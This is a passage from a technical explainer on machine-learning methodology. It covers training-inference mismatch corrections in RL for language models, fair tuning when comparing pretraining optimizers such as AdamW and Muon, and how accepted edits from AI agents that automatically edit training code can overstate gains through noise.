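where y_{<t} is the prompt and all the text before token t. An answer that the inference engine writes seven times too often gets a seventh of the weight, so the average update is correct again. But a product of thousands of ratios can be enormous, and one such answer can dominate a batch.

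Yao and colleagues instead give each token its own ratio and cap it at a constant C. This method, truncated importance sampling, is less noisy but leaves some bias because it caps the ratio and ignores the mismatch in the text before the token. The workshop version of their study, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that training improved in BF16 and was stable even with a heavily compressed sampler. Another variant, masking, discards any token or answer whose ratio is above C.

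PPO's ratio clipping doesn't correct for the mismatch between the inference and training engines. Many programs recompute the old probabilities with the training engine, so every probability ratio starts at 1 and the usual check on the first minibatch passes, although the answers came from a different policy. If the program uses the inference engine's probabilities instead, some ratios fall outside the clipping range before any update. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) calls this "phantom" clipping and reports that it stopped a small Qwen model from learning to write shorter answers, a test that any working program should pass within a few steps.

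Thinking Machines compared correcting for the mismatch between the sampling and training engines with removing it, in three runs on mathematics problems. With neither fix, the reward collapsed partway through training, and the loss spiked around step 318. With importance weights as the correction, training went smoothly and the KL divergence between the engines stayed around 0.001. With kernels that made the engines agree to the last bit, training also went smoothly, and the divergence was exactly zero, so no mismatch remained to correct.

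### Do corrections still help in FP16?

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the competing corrections differ once the mismatch is small. They switched both the sampling and training engines from BF16 to FP16, which made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

They designed their test set so that a sound method should reach nearly 100%. They sampled 40 answers to each MATH question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept the 1,460 questions that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They then trained the model on these questions in two code bases, verl and Oat, making four updates per batch. For GRPO, they used the Dr. GRPO variant, which omits the two disputed divisions, after fixing a bug in verl's version of it.

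| Format | Method | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | GRPO, no correction | 73% (verl), 84% (Oat) | collapsed |
| BF16 | GRPO, capped weight per token | 82% (verl), 88% (Oat) | collapsed |
| BF16 | GRPO, masked weight per answer | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16 | plain policy gradient, full weight per answer | 99% | stable |

The choice of correction determined whether training collapsed in BF16, but in FP16 all the methods performed almost the same, including GRPO with no correction for the mismatch. Researchers who compared these methods only in BF16 could therefore have mistaken an algorithm's tolerance of rounding errors for a more general improvement.

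The methods nearly tie in FP16 partly because they all approach 100% on this test, which leaves little room for them to differ. No method was consistently best on AIME either, where scores were not close to 100%. GRPO did slightly worse than the others on the 2024 problems and slightly better on the 2025 ones.

Before training, the model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in the much more precise FP32, so FP16 doesn't simply make it better at mathematics. Training in BF16 also became stable when the inference engine used FP32, though this made sampling nearly three times slower. Both results suggest that the mismatch causes the instability.

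The obvious objection to FP16 is its narrow range. Programs usually handle very small gradients by multiplying the loss by a large number, then dividing the gradients by the same number. Overflow is harder to avoid, and Qi and colleagues concede that it may cause engineering problems in extremely large models. However, they got better results with FP16 on a dense 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

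### A collapse in FP16

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems. Their FP16 run collapsed much as their BF16 run had. In the BF16 run, the mismatch rose sharply around step 300, just as accuracy fell. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small. If rounding were fixed noise, the learning rate should not have affected the mismatch, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that training moves the weights into regions where rounding matters more.

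They also prove that the gradient error is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length. In their runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to at least 3,000 within a few steps, which raises this limit ninefold. FP16 is eight times as precise as BF16, so longer answers could cancel its advantage, though the actual error may be smaller than the limit. Repeatedly halving the learning rate, on a schedule set by when answers suddenly lengthened, stabilized training in both formats. Of the importance-sampling corrections they tried in BF16, only capping token weights prevented the collapse.

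These results raise the possibility that the mismatch is a symptom of unstable training rather than its cause. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests this with VeXact, an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for bit. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, the run with vLLM began to degrade after step 280, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The run with VeXact kept improving and reached 0.753. The rest of the setup was the same, so the mismatch was a cause of the collapse. The mismatch may still grow as Zhang and colleagues describe.

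The same study used VeXact to judge corrections for GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and no correction, it fell to about 0.4 or to nearly zero, depending on which engine supplied the old probabilities. Capping token weights and also rejecting answers with a large total mismatch brought the reward close to VeXact's, but not above it. The thresholds for these corrections are hard to choose without a mismatch-free run to compare against.

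### Mixture-of-experts models and larger runs

Switching to FP16 reduces rounding errors, but the two engines can still choose different experts. Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with three seeds per method. Their correction, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), caps each token's ratio at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability for that token. The cap is 2.15 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. IcePop, an earlier method, discards tokens with ratios outside a fixed range. The table gives average percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

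| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 ± 0.4 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 68.5 ± 0.3 |
| Capped token weights | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 0.3 |
| IcePop | 34.2 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

FP16 added at most 0.3 points, while the best correction added 1.3 to 3.8. Yu and colleagues tested FP16 only as an alternative to the corrections, so their table doesn't show whether corrections still help after a switch to FP16. The small gain from FP16 is surprising given Qi and colleagues' results on a model of the same design, but Yu and colleagues' uncorrected runs didn't collapse, so FP16 had less to fix.

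CIS's lead over IcePop is less secure. On the first model, CIS scored below IcePop at every threshold that Yu and colleagues tried except 2.3, so tuning could account for the lead.

Evidence from larger models is still limited. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) reports a result from the company Fireworks on the model GLM-5.2. With a KL divergence of about 0.013 between the sampling and training engines, clipping discarded roughly 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. In a run where the engines matched bit for bit, clipping discarded no tokens and training remained stable.

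Exact agreement takes a lot of engineering. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* checked every kernel call in the model's forward pass and moved vLLM's own operations into the training program. Deterministic sampling also makes it easier to compare training code. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), two runs on an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves, so any difference between two such runs must come from a change in the code or settings.

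### Samplers with old or compressed weights

Many large systems don't try to keep the sampling and training policies equal. To save time, the inference engine may generate answers with old weights while training continues, or store the weights in 8 bits. Matching the kernels doesn't remove the difference caused by old weights. The verl documentation therefore treats the sampler as a separate policy.

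Marek and Ryabinin (2026) propose a correction that doesn't use ratios in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. A baseline normally cancels out because the gradients of the log-probabilities average zero under the policy. When a different sampler generates the tokens, that average isn't zero, so even an advantage that is the same for every token pushes the policy in some direction. Score centering subtracts the average from each token's gradient.

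Li and colleagues tested both this method and capped importance weights with each kind of sampler. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the Countdown number puzzle for 40 steps, three times per method. The old-weights sampler kept the initial weights for all 40 steps, a severe test. With a sampler that had neither problem, accuracy reached 46.5%.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler with old weights |
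|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped token weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

With the 8-bit sampler, score centering alone did as well as training without a mismatch. When the sampler used old model weights, score centering did worse than capped weights, and combining the two still fell well short of training without a mismatch. Li and colleagues explain that the rounding error stays roughly constant, while the gap from old weights grows with every update and then distorts the next one. The ranking of corrections can therefore reverse when the sampler changes, even if the training formula and the model stay the same.

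## Pretraining optimizers: how tuning the comparison changes the measured speedup

Unequal tuning can also create an apparent gain outside reinforcement learning. Pretraining, usually the most expensive stage of training a language model, teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow. Many papers have proposed an optimizer that reportedly reaches a given loss about twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives equally thoroughly and found that no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

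### What AdamW and Muon do

An optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the model's parameters. AdamW changes each parameter w separately, by the amount

$$\Delta w = -\eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}+\lambda w\right)$$

As in Adam, m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square, and ε is a small constant. When the gradient is steady, the fraction is close to 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size, so the learning rate η sets the step size. The λw term is weight decay, which pulls the parameter towards zero. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, it shrinks the parameter by 0.01% per step.

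Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced, works on a layer's whole matrix of weights. It splits the averaged gradient matrix into patterns of different strengths, using the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, and then gives every pattern the same strength by using UVᵀ instead. For example, suppose the gradient stays at the first of these matrices:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.99\\0.99&1.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{AdamW: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{Muon: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

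M is the sum of two patterns. In the strong one, all four entries are equal. In the other, which is a hundred times weaker, the diagonal entries have the opposite sign to the off-diagonal entries. AdamW's update keeps only the strong pattern, while Muon's contains both at equal strength. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications and leaves some parameters, such as the token embeddings, to AdamW.

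### How to measure a speedup

The speedup is the number of steps AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the new optimizer needs. If AdamW takes 10,000 steps and the new optimizer takes 5,000, for example, the speedup is 2. If a better learning rate then cuts AdamW's steps to 6,500, the speedup falls to 1.3, although the new optimizer hasn't changed.

Loss falls slowly as training gets longer, so a small difference in loss can look like a large speedup. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. A poor setting that raises AdamW's loss by 2% could therefore produce a measured speedup of about 1.4 times by itself.

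### Ten alternatives after equal tuning

Wen and colleagues trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They used one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The tuning had three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and data, they varied one setting at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. For AdamW, the search covered eight settings, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size.
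2. For six larger combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale.
3. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, they predicted those settings from a formula fitted to the first 12 combinations.

To calculate speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses and read off how much data AdamW would need to match each alternative.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Speedup after equal tuning | Main problem with the original comparison |
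|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | not significant below 0.5 billion parameters | low learning rate for AdamW |
| MARS | 2 | under 1.2 on average for its class | low learning rate for AdamW |
| Cautious | 2 | under 1.2 on average for its class | low learning rate for AdamW |
| Soap | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 at 300 and 520 million | none serious, since AdamW had its own search |
| Muon | 1.3 to 2 | about 1.3 for small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion | low learning rate for AdamW in the study claiming 2 |

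The optimizers that kept the largest gains, including Muon and Soap, all work on whole matrices, but their advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, AdamW finished with a loss of 2.752 and Muon with 2.748, and Muon's average score on ten benchmarks was no better than AdamW's.

That last speedup is hard to measure precisely. Doubling the data from four to eight times the Chinchilla amount lowered AdamW's loss by 0.035, so Muon's lead of 0.004 is worth roughly 10% more data. When Wen and colleagues checked their predicted AdamW settings against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, the predictions were within 0.003 of the best loss, and an error of that size would be most of Muon's lead. Still, the speedup roughly agrees with *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), which reports that Muon needs 10% to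 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a speedup of 1.11 to 1.18.

### Which settings produced the larger claims

The learning rate mattered most. Several of the papers claiming a twofold speedup used a recipe from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues made AdamW nearly twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters by tuning the learning rate alone, enough to account for the whole claimed speedup.

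The first version of the MARS paper itself showed that AdamW did much better with a learning rate of 0.003. Sophia's case is closer to an implementation detail. Its developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data. Wen and colleagues found that incomplete shuffling makes high learning rates unstable, so the search settled on a low one. So a flaw in the surrounding code can weaken the baseline even when the search is fair.

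Giving both optimizers the same weight decay isn't fair either, because the best value was about 0.1 for AdamW on small models but about 0.6 for Lion, another of the ten alternatives. The runs at 1.2 billion parameters and the basic Chinchilla amount of data show how much this can matter, with Muon reaching a loss of 2.886.

| AdamW's weight decay | AdamW's loss | Muon's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.946 | 0.060 |
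| 0.1 (the usual value) | 2.916 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 (the best value found) | 2.905 | 0.019 |

Moving from the usual weight decay to the best one removes more than a third of Muon's lead.

The measured speedup also depends on when researchers compare the runs. The loss curves of two optimizers can cross during learning-rate annealing, so the one that leads halfway through may finish behind. Wen and colleagues criticize one experiment in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), the Moonshot paper that claimed a speedup of about 2, for comparing models before the learning rate had finished decaying. In the paper's other experiments, AdamW's learning rate was between 0.0008 and 0.0009, which Wen and colleagues consider low. The abstract discloses both of the paper's changes to Muon, which were adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates.

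### A second benchmark with a different ranking

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters and found that ordinary training settings can change which optimizer performs best. In one experiment, they compared AdamW and Soap on a 583-million-parameter model, first with settings like those in the Soap paper and then with their own. They lowered the final learning rate from 10% to 1% of its peak, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and dropped an extra penalty called z-loss. AdamW then came out ahead of Soap.

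The original version of Muon applies no weight decay to the matrices it updates. Adding it, as Moonshot did, also greatly improved the results at all three model sizes tested.

The two benchmarks disagree about which alternative is best. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS and AdEMAMix, an AdamW variant with a second, slower running average, were well ahead at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than MARS and did not test AdEMAMix. Wen and colleagues mostly attribute the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, where gradients are noisy and extra averaging helps, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Semenov and colleagues also carried over learning rates from smaller models to the 720-million-parameter model, and Wen and colleagues got better results with higher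 ones. Familiarity with AdEMAMix may also have played a part, since Semenov's coauthor Pagliardini led the paper that introduced it.

### Poor tuning can also hide a real gain

Qiu and colleagues dispute that the speedup declines with model size. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then used formulas to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. With a formula suited to each optimizer, Muon, Soap and Shampoo (an older matrix-based method) stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its efficiency at the largest size fell below 1.1 times AdamW's. They also tried halving and doubling the chosen settings on the larger models, which never improved the result for any of the four optimizers.

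This may explain the decline that Wen and colleagues measured. They treated a setting as independent of scale if one value kept the loss within 0.0064 of the best everywhere they tested, a tolerance larger than Muon's final lead of 0.004. Under this rule, they retuned AdamW's weight decay for larger models but left Muon's at 0.1. Muon may have been at a disadvantage at 1.2 billion parameters, much as AdamW had been in earlier papers. In the PPO study, Engstrom and colleagues also searched settings more widely for one program than for another.

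*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead researcher, also points to weight decay. It notes that normalization layers largely cancel the effect of a weight matrix's overall size, so the matrix's direction matters most. A step of length 0.01 turns a vector of length 1 about ten times as far as a vector of length 10. Weight decay controls the length of the weights, and so indirectly how fast their direction changes. The paper's method, Hyperball, instead fixes the length of both the weights and the step. With Hyperball, Muon kept a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 1.1 under ordinary weight decay.

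Some of that speedup may come from Hyperball, which also helps Adam. Results from a public contest with a fixed model and data separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives the number of steps needed to reach a loss of about 3.28.

| | Ordinary weight decay | Hyperball |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,625 | 4,875 |
| Muon | 3,325 | 3,325 |

Switching to Muon gives a speedup of 1.69 with ordinary weight decay and 1.47 with Hyperball. The second figure slightly overstates Muon's advantage, because the Adam run with Hyperball ended at a lower loss than the others. The contest entries may not have been tuned equally, but Muon has a large advantage in both comparisons.

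The total amount of tuning can matter as much as whether each optimizer gets the same amount. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) tried 23 settings per optimizer on small language and vision models, then ran the best with five seeds. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. But with a single setting picked at random, Muon's average loss over training was 13.7% above its best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten tries, both were within 1% of their best. A researcher with little time to tune could reasonably prefer AdamW.

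The same experiments show that training in fewer steps doesn't always take less time. With the standard Muon code on one GPU, the optimizer's calculations took more than half of the training time. After equal time, AdamW was ahead on both language models, which had at most 34 million parameters. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that good code can keep the overhead per step below 10% on larger models.

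### Evidence from larger models

The largest direct comparison is *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), in which NVIDIA researchers trained two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion on 1 trillion. The table gives benchmark scores in percent. MMLU and MMLU-Pro test general knowledge, and the last three rows are averages over several tests.

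| Benchmark | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon with double batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.38 | 73.71 | 74.59 | 74.89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.45 | 58.19 | 57.52 | 59.60 |
| Coding | 62.22 | 62.23 | 58.97 | 63.48 |
| Mathematics | 79.65 | 82.52 | 84.04 | 80.79 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 81.89 | 82.38 | 82.66 | 83.31 |

On the 30-billion-parameter model, with the same batch size for both optimizers, Muon matched or beat AdamW on every reported score and had a lower training loss. This is good evidence that Muon's advantage doesn't disappear by 1.2 billion parameters. The comparison on an even larger model is harder to interpret because the Muon run also used a bigger batch that grew in stages. On that model, AdamW did better in mathematics. The scores have no error margins.

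Muon's clearest benefit at this scale was with large batches. AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon and an improved version of Soap still trained well with up to 100 million tokens per step. In a run of 3 trillion tokens, raising the batch size from 25 million to 75 million tokens cuts the number of steps from about 120,000 to 40,000. A company with enough GPUs can finish sooner, even if the total computation stays the same.

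Khona and colleagues scaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's and used the same learning rate for both instead of tuning each separately, a shortcut that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect for Muon. Other large comparisons have similar limits. Wen, Dang and colleagues got a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's with Muon and Hyperball on an 8-billion-parameter model, but chose both sets of settings by hand. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports that a Muon variant needs about half as much computation as AdamW on large mixture-of-experts models, with settings carried over from a smaller model. These results make a real advantage likely, but they don't establish its size under equal tuning.

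Developers of large models have adopted Muon anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2, the last of which trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives faster convergence and better stability as reasons for using Muon. Adoption shows that Muon works at full scale, but not how AdamW would have performed on the same models.

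These models also don't all use the same version of Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies Muon separately to each attention head's part of some matrices and reports better results than with the ordinary version. PyTorch offers three rules for scaling Muon's updates. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, Moonshot's rule makes the step 12.8 times as long as the default rule at the same learning rate. A paper that reports only "Muon" and a learning rate therefore leaves out a detail that could decide the comparison.

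Even a fair comparison of pretraining loss may not predict which model is better after further training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models.

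## Training code written by AI agents: what the accepted edits are

AI agents now search for better training code largely on their own. An agent edits the code, runs the training and keeps the edit if the score improves. Most accepted edits resemble the details Engstrom and colleagues found in PPO's code, such as normalization, initial weights and schedules. No one has to credit the gains to a named idea, but the list of accepted edits can still mislead readers about which ones mattered.

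### The edit-and-keep loop

The best-known program of this kind is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Schmid (2026), in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, describes its loop roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads the history of earlier experiments and edits one file, which contains the training code.
2. The program trains a small model for five minutes.
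3. A separate evaluation, which the agent can't edit, measures the score.
4. If the score improved, the edit stays and the next experiment builds on it. Otherwise the program restores the previous version.

The score is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Because the training time is fixed, faster code trains the model on more text, so an edit that only saves time can also improve the score.

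According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), some critics objected that automated machine learning tools had run similar loops for years. Karpathy replied that the older tools were far weaker, because an agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. An agent can make more kinds of changes than a search over a fixed list of settings can, and the edits it keeps show whether it uses that freedom.

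### What autoresearch changed in nanochat

Karpathy ran the agent on nanochat, his code for training small language models, which he had already tuned. Over two days it ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 edits that helped. nanochat's *Leaderboard* tracks how long eight GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and its edits together cut the time for a 24-layer model from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%.

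Most of the time saved came from needing fewer training tokens. The new run used 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 9.5, a cut of 8%. If the model's size stayed the same, training took only about 3% less time per token.

There is good evidence that the 20 edits help when taken together. Seven identical runs of the previous recipe scored between 0.251 and 0.268 on CORE. Three of them fell short of GPT-2's score of 0.2565, though the average of all seven exceeded it. Five runs of the new recipe averaged 0.269 despite the shorter training. If both recipes are equally noisy, the new average is nearly four standard errors above the old one. However, the leaderboard doesn't list a separate score for any of the edits.

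Schmid's list of what the agent fixed can be sorted by kind:

| Kind | Edits |
|---|---|
| Normalization | a multiplier after the normalization inside attention |
| Initialization | different starting weights |
| Optimizer settings | AdamW's averaging constants; regularization for the value embeddings, which had none |
| Schedules | how weight decay changes during training |
| Architecture settings | a wider attention window |
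| New ideas | none listed |

The first edit only multiplies the scores in an attention layer by 3. The layer scores how relevant each earlier token is, then turns the scores into weights with an exponential function. Normalization limits the range of the scores. If they run from −1 to 1, for example, the most relevant token can get at most e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the least relevant one, so the layer spreads its attention too widely. Multiplying the scores by 3 raises that limit to e⁶, or about 400.

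An earlier, smaller run kept much the same kinds of edits. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, includes Karpathy's plot of the run's 83 experiments. The 15 kept edits changed settings such as batch size, learning rates, initialization and the pattern of attention windows.

In the Hacker News comments on *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), Karpathy conceded that the agent seems to default to something like hyperparameter tuning without more specific instructions. In a second round, after he told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model quickly, the training time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The agent still did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new architecture code, and Karpathy names two additions that helped. The smear gate mixes a little of the previous token's representation into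 the current one, and the backout connection lets the model subtract an earlier layer's output before it predicts. Both were already known in the field, though new to nanochat. Karpathy didn't say how much of the second saving came from these additions rather than from tuning.

### The edits that won in other searches

The contest behind modded-nanogpt has also accepted work by agents. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found four records from late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an AI agent alongside a person:

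| Agent | Change |
|---|---|
| Hiverge | better distributed training, and gates on skip connections |
| Locus | several steps of the loss calculation combined into one GPU program |
| Aster | more efficient memory access in GPU programs |
| Station | a higher minimum learning rate, and shorter texts early in training |

The Locus and Aster records speed up a calculation without changing it, so apart from rounding they shouldn't affect what the model learns at each step. METR judged all four records to be real improvements but none to be a deep idea. It also cautioned that four records are weak evidence that agents have fewer deep ideas than people, since recent human records look similar. Agents have also improved since then.

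A much larger set of edits comes from Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. They gave each agent one area, such as architecture, data or optimization, and let them all read a shared log. Nobody intervened once a search had started. The three tasks were to train a language model that fits into 16 megabytes, train a 12-layer nanochat model within a fixed time, and train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible.

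| Task | Measure | Start | End | Trials | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| nanochat, 12 layers | CORE (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| Image classifier | seconds (lower is better) | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 | 4 |

The agents kept 45 of 1,197 edits. Another 592 ran properly but didn't help, and most of the rest crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. By a strict count, 13.1% of the submitted edits concerned the architecture, but that figure includes failures, so it doesn't show the share among accepted edits. Ning and colleagues say the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

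The nanochat gain of 39% is far larger than the others, and an important part of it came from speeding up attention. In the original code, most attention layers attended only to a limited window of earlier text. This should reduce computation, but on the researchers' GPUs these layers used a slow routine. An agent made every layer attend to the whole text, which let the code use a fast routine, and later edits used the time saved to train on more text. The 39% therefore depends partly on the hardware, because the same edit would save less time or none on a machine where the windowed layers already ran fast.

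### Later edits help less

Accepted edits become rarer and bring smaller gains as a search goes on. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) analyzed public logs of agents that tried to improve the code of published papers. In the first two iterations, 70% of edits helped, with an average gain of 3.6%. From the sixth iteration on, 43% helped, with an average gain of 0.3%.

The small-language-model search by Ning and colleagues shows a similar decline. Its first 200 trials produced 16 accepted edits that together lowered the score by 0.0079, or about 0.0005 each. The next 700 produced 20 more, which lowered it by another 0.0009, or less than 0.00005 each.

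The obvious reason is that agents use up the easy improvements first, but they also seem to get worse at predicting which edits will work. Ji and Ding showed language models pairs of proposed edits and asked which was better. In most pairs, one edit had helped and the other hadn't. When the models answered consistently, they were right 82.8% of the time if the code contained few successful edits, but only 56.9% if it contained three or more. Giving the models short notes on how similar edits had turned out raised the later figure to 83.5%. Ji and Ding point out that late edits may also differ from early ones in kind and difficulty, so the accumulated changes didn't necessarily cause the drop.

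Some of the late edits counted as helpful in the 43% probably did nothing. An edit counted as helpful if it improved the measured score at all, and a useless edit will do that about half the time when the score is noisy. Chance can't explain all of the late successes, though, because then no notes could have helped the models predict them so well.

In Ji and Ding's nanochat runs, the largest single gain came from a smaller batch size. In one run, the agent raised weight decay from 0.2 to 0.25, then to 0.30 and 0.35, and kept each change. These appear in the log as three accepted edits, although a researcher would describe them as tuning one setting.

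### Order, interactions and bundled edits

A log of accepted edits lists a gain next to each change, as an ablation table does, but each gain was measured only on top of the edits already accepted. Twenty edits that can each be on or off have about a million combinations, and the accepted versions of the code cover only 21 of them.

If either of two changes can produce the whole gain alone, as in the earlier invented example, the agent keeps whichever it tries first and rejects the other, so the log lists the whole gain under that first change. If the changes help only when combined, an agent that tries them one at a time rejects both and never finds the improvement.

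An accepted edit can also become harmful later. Prime Intellect, a company that let agents compete in a nanoGPT speed contest, removed the components of its best programs one at a time. In the most thorough round, these removals improved the record by about 20 training steps, because some accepted components were hurting performance. The agent also retuned some settings in that round, which may have contributed to the gain.

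A commit (one saved version of the code) can also contain more than one change. The attention edit by Ning and colleagues changed both what most layers could attend to and how fast they ran. The improvement in CORE therefore combines the effects of wider attention and more training text, and the log alone isn't enough to separate them.

A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that five-minute runs are biased toward edits that help early, even if those edits limit how far the model can improve later. The optimizer comparisons had the same problem when loss curves crossed late in training. Nanochat's edits, applied together, did carry over to a larger model and a much longer run.

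### How the loop selects lucky runs

Suppose we know the current code's true average score exactly, and the score of any single run varies around its average with normally distributed noise ε of standard deviation σ. The agent tries an edit that does nothing and runs it once. The loop accepts it whenever the noise happens to be favorable, which is half the time. Among the accepted runs, the average apparent gain is

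$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid \varepsilon > 0] = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

The same calculation works for edits that have an effect. In the table, effects and gains are in multiples of σ.

| True effect | Chance of acceptance | Average apparent gain if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 0.64 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 |

The measured gain from an accepted edit is close to the true effect when that effect is large, but much too high when it is small. The loop also accepts nearly a third of edits that do moderate harm. The measured gain is therefore a poor guide to any edit whose true effect is smaller than the noise, and late in a search most edits may have effects that small.

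A real loop doesn't know the current score exactly. If it compares each new run with the recorded score of the last accepted one, a lucky run makes the next acceptance harder. When k runs use equally good code, the last has a 1/k chance of being the best so far. An agent that tried 700 useless edits would then accept about six of them (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1), and the final score would look about 3.1σ better than the starting code's average. Karpathy's agent kept about 20, more than luck alone would explain. But a real improvement can make acceptance easier again, so a search that finds some useful edits can accept more than six useless ones.

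A record score set by a lucky run can also cause good edits to be rejected. If the recorded score is 2σ better than the code's true average, an edit that improves that average by 1σ has only a 16% chance of beating the record.

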